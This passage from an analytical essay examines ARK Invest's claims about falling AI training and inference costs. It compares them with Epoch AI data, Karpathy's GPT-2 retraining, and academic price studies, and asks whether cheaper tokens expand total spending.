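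Retraining an old model is a more direct check. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, did this in early 2026 with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. He estimated that the original training in 2019 cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. His version scored slightly higher on a set of language tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73 to rent. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 60% a year. If it had fallen 75% a year, it would have been under $3.

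| Source of the estimate | Hardware | Software | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK's 2024 forecast | 53% | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-3-level figures, 2020 to 2022 | 47% | 41% | 69% |
| Epoch AI for chips, Ho and colleagues for software | 33% | 65% | 76% |
| Karpathy's GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | not separated | not separated | 60% |

Karpathy's result is a single case, and someone could probably have done it more cheaply. But it uses real prices and a finished model at the end of a seven-year span, which makes it better evidence than the pair of estimates behind ARK's 70%. It also fits the finding that small models have gained less from new algorithms, and it closely matches ARK's 2022 forecast of 60%.

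### Why the newest models still cost more

By contrast, the cost of training the most advanced models of the day has risen. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated costs for up to 45 such models and found that hardware and energy for the final training run had become 2.4 times more expensive each year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. In Epoch AI's table of these estimates, Google's translation model GNMT cost about $200,000 in 2016, and the most advanced models later cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) compared Lambda's figure for GPT-3 with estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at 3.5 times a year.

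The cost of training a given model can fall while spending on leading models rises because companies spend the savings, and more, on larger runs. Suppose a leading model costs $100 million to train and ARK's figure of a 75% annual cost decline is right. A year later, a model of the same ability costs $25 million, while the new leading model costs $350 million. After three years, the figures are $1.6 million and $4.3 billion. Each year, a dollar achieves four times as much and companies spend 3.5 times as much on the leading run, so matching that run with the original methods and prices would cost 14 times as much each year.

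The frontier figures also give a rough check on ARK's hardware rate. According to Epoch AI, the computation used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the cost grows only 3.5-fold, each unit of computation becomes 30% cheaper a year, which is close to Epoch's chip trend and well short of ARK's 53%. The older estimate of 2.4-fold cost growth would imply a 52% annual decline, almost exactly ARK's figure, but it covers a different period, starting in 2016. Chips also account for only about half of the cost in the older estimates, and other hardware and energy account for the rest. If chips alone became 53% cheaper, the same computation would cost only about 27% less.

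Speakers confused the two kinds of cost on a May 2026 panel, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. Wood argued that falling costs made the AI boom unlike the dot-com bubble. The writer Sebastian Mallaby objected, "Costs coming down? CapEx in AI is off the charts." Wood answered that Wright's Law concerns cost per unit. She said that the combined cost of AI hardware and software was falling 54% per cumulative doubling and that training costs were down 75%.

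Her answer resolves the apparent contradiction, since total spending can rise sharply while the price of each unit falls. The 54% is harder to interpret, because Wood described the unit only as "data per unit of a computing power". If both her figures describe the same series, cumulative production must be growing about 3.4-fold a year, whereas Epoch's data show chip sales growing 2.5-fold. If cumulative production slowed to that pace, a 54% decline per doubling would amount to a 64% decline a year. A learning rate above 50% would also imply runaway growth, unless production counts only chips and not software, as in ARK's 2024 charts.

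Mallaby worried about the companies that train the models, rating their technology A+ and their business model C−. Falling unit costs do little to resolve that worry. On ARK's figures, a company that froze its training budget would still get four times as much from it every year, but competitors that kept up with the frontier trend would get 14 times as much.

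## Inference cost: the price of using a model of fixed ability

AI companies earn back what they spend on training by selling inference, usually at a list price per million tokens. ARK says the price of a fixed level of ability is falling even faster than the cost of training. This measure allows a buyer to switch to a newer, cheaper model as long as it performs as well. Since 2024, ARK has published six figures for this decline.

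| Published | ARK's figure | Times cheaper after a year | Prices behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 86% a year | 7 | GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2021 to November 2023 |
| January 2024 | 92% a year | 12.5 | GPT-4-32k to GPT-4 Turbo, March to November 2023 |
| January 2025 | 90% a year | 10 | No new prices |
| 2026 | Over 99% in a year | Over 100 | o1-preview at $28.90 to gpt-oss-20B at $0.10 |
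| 2026 | 91% in eight months | 36 | o3 at $3.50 to DeepSeek V3.2 at $0.32 |
| March 2026 | 95% a year | 20 | Models scoring above 50% on benchmarks |

The first two figures come from ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024*, which compares OpenAI's list prices. The 92% is based on less than eight months, during which the price fell about fivefold. ARK started from GPT-4-32k, a more expensive version of GPT-4 that accepted longer inputs. According to Epoch AI, standard GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 that November, a fall of 76% a year. ARK's choice is defensible because GPT-4 Turbo accepted inputs four times as long as GPT-4-32k did, but many buyers didn't need the extra length.

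The 90% figure comes from the January 2025 newsletter by Korus, which applies Downing's even split between hardware and software to both inference and training. If hardware accounts for half of a tenfold annual fall, chips alone must make inference 3.2 times cheaper every year, a 68% decline. For comparison, ARK puts the annual decline in training costs due to hardware at 53%, and Epoch AI's chip data imply a 33% decline.

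For the 2026 outlook, Downing and Soja found that the price of using a model that scores above 40 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, fell 289-fold from OpenAI's o1-preview to its gpt-oss-20B. In *AI Productivity*, Downing and Soja (2026) used the same company's coding index and found a 91% fall in price for software development between April and December 2025. They also charted yearly price declines on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The declines ranged from 58% to 99.7%, with a median of 95%.

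That median is probably the source of the table's last figure, which ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* (2026) reports as an average. The declines behind the median vary widely. A 58% decline makes a model 2.4 times cheaper after a year, and a 99.7% decline makes it more than 300 times cheaper.

### Price trends without a learning rate

These figures are price trends over time, like Moore's Law in the looser sense economists use, not applications of Wright's Law. ARK plots inference prices against dates or groups them by benchmark, and it gives neither a cumulative count of tokens served nor a learning rate.

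In the January 2025 newsletter, Korus applies Wright's Law to satellite bandwidth, forecasting its cost from a 45% decline for every cumulative doubling of capacity in orbit. Downing's item on AI, on the same page, gives only yearly rates. He uses them to predict that running OpenAI's o3 model on a puzzle, which cost thousands of dollars in computing, will eventually cost pennies. If the cost falls 90% a year, it drops from $3,000 to three cents in five years. A Wright's Law forecast would also need an estimate of the tokens served over those five years, which Downing doesn't give.

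### How Epoch AI measures the decline

Epoch AI's March 2025 study makes ARK's comparison more systematically, across six benchmarks. The researchers choose a score, such as the one GPT-4 achieved at its release, and list each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of price against time. The slope gives the yearly rate at which the price changed.

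Their best-known result is that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell 40-fold per year. This result is based on six models.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
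| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line starts at $53.03 and ends at $0.08, a 663-fold fall in 1.75 years:

yearly factor = 663^(1/1.75) ≈ 41

A price that falls by a factor of f a year declines by 1 − 1/f, so a 40-fold fall is a 97.5% decline. The actual prices at the two ends give only 27-fold a year, or 96%, because the line starts above the first price and finishes below the last. The price also fell very unevenly, dropping 46-fold in under eleven weeks, between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then only 8% in the next seven months. The required score is also low, since each question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%.

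Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, or 89% to 99.9%, depending on the benchmark and score. ARK's claims are unremarkable by this measure, since its 86% is just below the range, its 90% is near the bottom, and its 95% and 99% are well inside.

The slowest and fastest rates of decline depend heavily on the score and the starting date. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $2 to $0.07 in 19 months, which is one of the trends of about ninefold a year. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. The rate of 900-fold a year comes from a fit to four models, and prices did not fall at that rate for a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

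### Price per token and price per task

Someone who wants a question answered pays for all the tokens the model uses:

price of a task = price per token × tokens per task

This matters most for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens per answer, while a reasoning model costs $2 per million and uses 5,000. The price per token has fallen 80%, but the price per answer has doubled, from half a cent to one cent. ARK's 99% comparison starts and ends with reasoning models, so the distortion is probably smaller there than in a comparison that starts with GPT-4, but ARK doesn't publish the token counts needed to check this.

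Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the problem by calculating the cost of running an entire benchmark. Using data from April 2024 to October 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price at the time, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, or 80 to 90%. When they included all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

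They also found that the rate of decline depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, they had just 19 models, and their error margins were wide enough to include the possibility of no decline. ARK names three models in giving its 91% figure for software development.

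Meanwhile, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. As with training, buyers spent the savings on better performance.

The most recent series is by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September. They calculated the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. This cost fell 47% a quarter, or 92% (13-fold) a year. In their main example, an o3 model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, uses Artificial Analysis data and reports an even faster decline,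 with the cost per task at a given level falling to about a thirtieth in a year.

So ARK's 90% figure still holds when cost is measured per question instead of per token. But extrapolation is a problem because Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows the longer a level of performance has been available. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Over two years, the first rate would cut the cost of a $100 job to under two cents, and the second to $4.53. ARK's 99% figure covers the first year after o1-preview, when the decline is normally fastest, so it is a poor guide to what the same ability will cost in its third or fourth year.

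*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the methods of official price statistics to about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and finds much slower declines. The price of an unchanged model fell only about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell 52% a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens.

Zhu's estimate differs from Roodman and Bye's 92% in large part because the two figures describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye's buyer always switches to the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that a careful shopper would avoid. Zhu's quality adjustment is also fragile. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the index by 0.49 log points a year, against an estimate of 0.73. This hardly changes the ranking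 of the models, so the price index can still be unreliable when the ranking looks reliable.

### Smaller models, better chips and thinner margins

Much of the decline comes from small models matching the performance of older, larger ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. In September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 64% and cost $0.08. The price fell 750-fold. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller size accounts for a factor of about 58. The remaining factor of about 13, a decline of about 59% a year, has to come from better chips, better software for running models, and lower margins.

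A forecast for a model of fixed size leaves out the savings from smaller models reaching the same ability. Gartner (2026) expects the cost to providers of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. At ARK's January 2025 rate, the same fall would take a single year. A 90% fall over five years works out to 37% a year, close to the 33% that Epoch AI's data imply for chips.

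Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms. They looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because any company can run one and competition should keep its price near cost. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, prices still fell by a factor of three (67%) each year. Hardware and competition together would then account for a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 in the overall five- to tenfold decline. ARK's even split would require a factor of 3.2 from hardware alone. The threefold estimate assumes that margins on open-weight models stayed about the same, which is hard to check.

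In other cases, margins clearly changed. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that o1-preview cost 83 times as much per input token as the average non-reasoning model when it appeared in late 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than the $15 OpenAI charged for o1. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power, which goes a little too far because R1 may also have been cheaper to run. But ARK's 99% series starts at the peak of this premium, so part of the fall it records came from the end of a near-monopoly, which can happen only once for each new kind of model. Prices can also drop because a company sells at a loss to win customers.

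Du's main result is that prices within market tiers fall much more slowly than ARK's figures suggest. Models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens halve in price every 1.10 years, a fall of 47% a year. Those between $0.50 and $5 halve every 1.55 years, a fall of 36% a year. Above $5 there is hardly any trend. The fits are loose, explaining 19% of the variation in the cheapest tier and 31% in the middle one.

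Sorting models into tiers by price hides most of the decline in the cost of a fixed ability. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. By July 2024, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 and did better than GPT-4 on several benchmarks. That drop from the top tier to the bottom one doesn't count as a price cut in either tier. Du's figures are more informative about customers who always buy the same class of product. Customers who insist on the best current model have seen little reduction in the price per token.

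### Does cheaper inference raise total use?

ARK expects falling prices to expand the market, and in its talk on the 2026 outlook it cites the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Downing makes the same argument about AI, with programmers as his example: as coding models improved relative to their price, developers used more tokens. His main evidence is OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. The number of tokens it handled grew more than 25-fold in about a year from December 2024. ForkLog reports that ARK later put the increase at 28-fold.

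People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so growth in token use is to be expected as prices fall. For the market to grow in dollars, use has to rise by a larger factor than the price falls. ARK's two headline numbers, a 99% fall in price and a 25-fold rise in use, would together reduce spending to 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 times its earlier level, a fall of 75%. Use would have had to grow 100-fold to keep spending level.

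Spending rose even though the price of a fixed level of ability fell. Downing and Soja put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7 billion in 2024 and $29 billion in 2025. The most likely explanation is that customers moved to better, more expensive models, so the average price they paid fell by far less than 99%. In that case better performance, which Downing also credits, may explain as much of the growth as lower prices do. The revenue figures are stronger evidence of a growing market than the token counts are, but neither can separate the effect of better performance from that of lower prices.

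OpenRouter is a weak guide to the whole market for other reasons. Its traffic grows when developers switch to it from another service, even if they use no more AI than before. It also grows when reasoning models use more tokens on the same task. Because OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, it probably attracts the customers who care most about price.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the industry's growth in capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, at 4.6-fold in a year. A service that grows 25-fold while the industry's capacity grows about fivefold is probably gaining market share, though the two figures cover different periods and companies can serve more tokens from the same chips by using smaller models. Use has also risen fast elsewhere. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud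 business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire previous history.

A cleaner test of the Jevons argument would measure how use changes when a company cuts the price of a model without changing the model itself. Zhu estimates that the price of an unchanged model falls only about 10% a year, which is less than ARK's figures might suggest.
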